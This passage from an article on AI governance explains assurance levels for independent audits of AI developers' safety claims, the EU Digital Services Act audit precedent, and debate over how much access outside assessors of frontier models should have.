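| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside, with some filters switched off, and read selected documents | The auditors found no serious problem in that system, but relied heavily on what the company told them |
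| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Remove safeguards, repeat some of the company's tests, read decision records and interview staff in several departments | Honest mistakes are less likely, but deliberate deception could have escaped the auditors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Study the models' internal workings and investigate any area of concern | The auditors would probably have found subtle errors, and they also looked for deception |
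| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify the company's systems, computing hardware and governance, looking for active deception | The auditors have ruled out deception serious enough to change their conclusions |

An assurance level describes confidence in a finding, not how safe the company is. In principle, auditors could conclude at AAL-3, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards were very poor. A seal showing only "AAL-3" would therefore be misleading, because buyers might read it as a high safety rating.

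A simple pass might also hide how much the auditor was able to check. An AAL-1 auditor could read OpenAI's review policy and interview a few key staff. An AAL-2 auditor would see release checklists and records of disputes, and could learn from interviews whether staff followed the policy. They would also look for statistical signatures in a model's output to confirm that the model they had tested was the one on sale. Even an AAL-2 audit might not detect falsified release logs.

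In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, shows that the pilot with Apollo and other evaluators has some features of AAL-2, including on-site work and discussions with employees. The evaluators' reports should show whether a few months of such access is enough to confirm claims like the one about Control Room.

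### Are only the criteria missing?

Brown argues that the AI field is wasting effort reinventing assurance. Professional standards already cover independence, evidence, quality control and the form of the report, and he thinks the field still lacks criteria for how AI systems should behave. His firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and trains auditors, so it would benefit if the field followed his advice.

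The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, is a good precedent for auditing AI developers' safety claims. The European Commission based the audit method on the assurance standard ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. The big accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risks. They had much more trouble judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria for it. Each firm had to develop its own, so two firms could have judged the same algorithm by different standards.

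Brown also acknowledges that auditors need guidance on how much evidence is enough when a system's answers vary between runs, and that few people are skilled in both assurance and AI. Desai makes a similar point about skills and adds that the White House accord doesn't define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

Brown's diagnosis fits the claims about OpenAI's reviews and its 35-second halts, for which a small committee could probably write usable criteria in a few weeks. It fits "acceptable risk" less well, because a criterion for that claim would have to state how much danger some people may impose on others, and no technical committee could make that choice neutrally. The existing rules also leave an old problem unsolved, since ISAE 3000 lets a company commission its own examination, much as Gujarat's plants hired their own auditors.

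The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, gives outside assessors a smaller role. It says assessors can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Assessors can confirm a developer's results, test its claims with their own methods or supply expertise the company lacks. Developers would decide when to bring them in and how deeply they look. The forum thinks a few targeted checks may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds.

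The practical case for this is that few organisations can do the work, so it makes sense to send them where the danger is greatest. But "far from the threshold" is itself a claim that a model lacks a capability, which is one of the hardest kinds of claim to confirm. A developer that misjudged its model would also be the one deciding that the model needed little outside testing. An independent body could reduce this risk by choosing a few supposedly low-risk models at random each year and testing them fully. This would take little of the assessors' time, and developers would know that the body might check any rating they gave.
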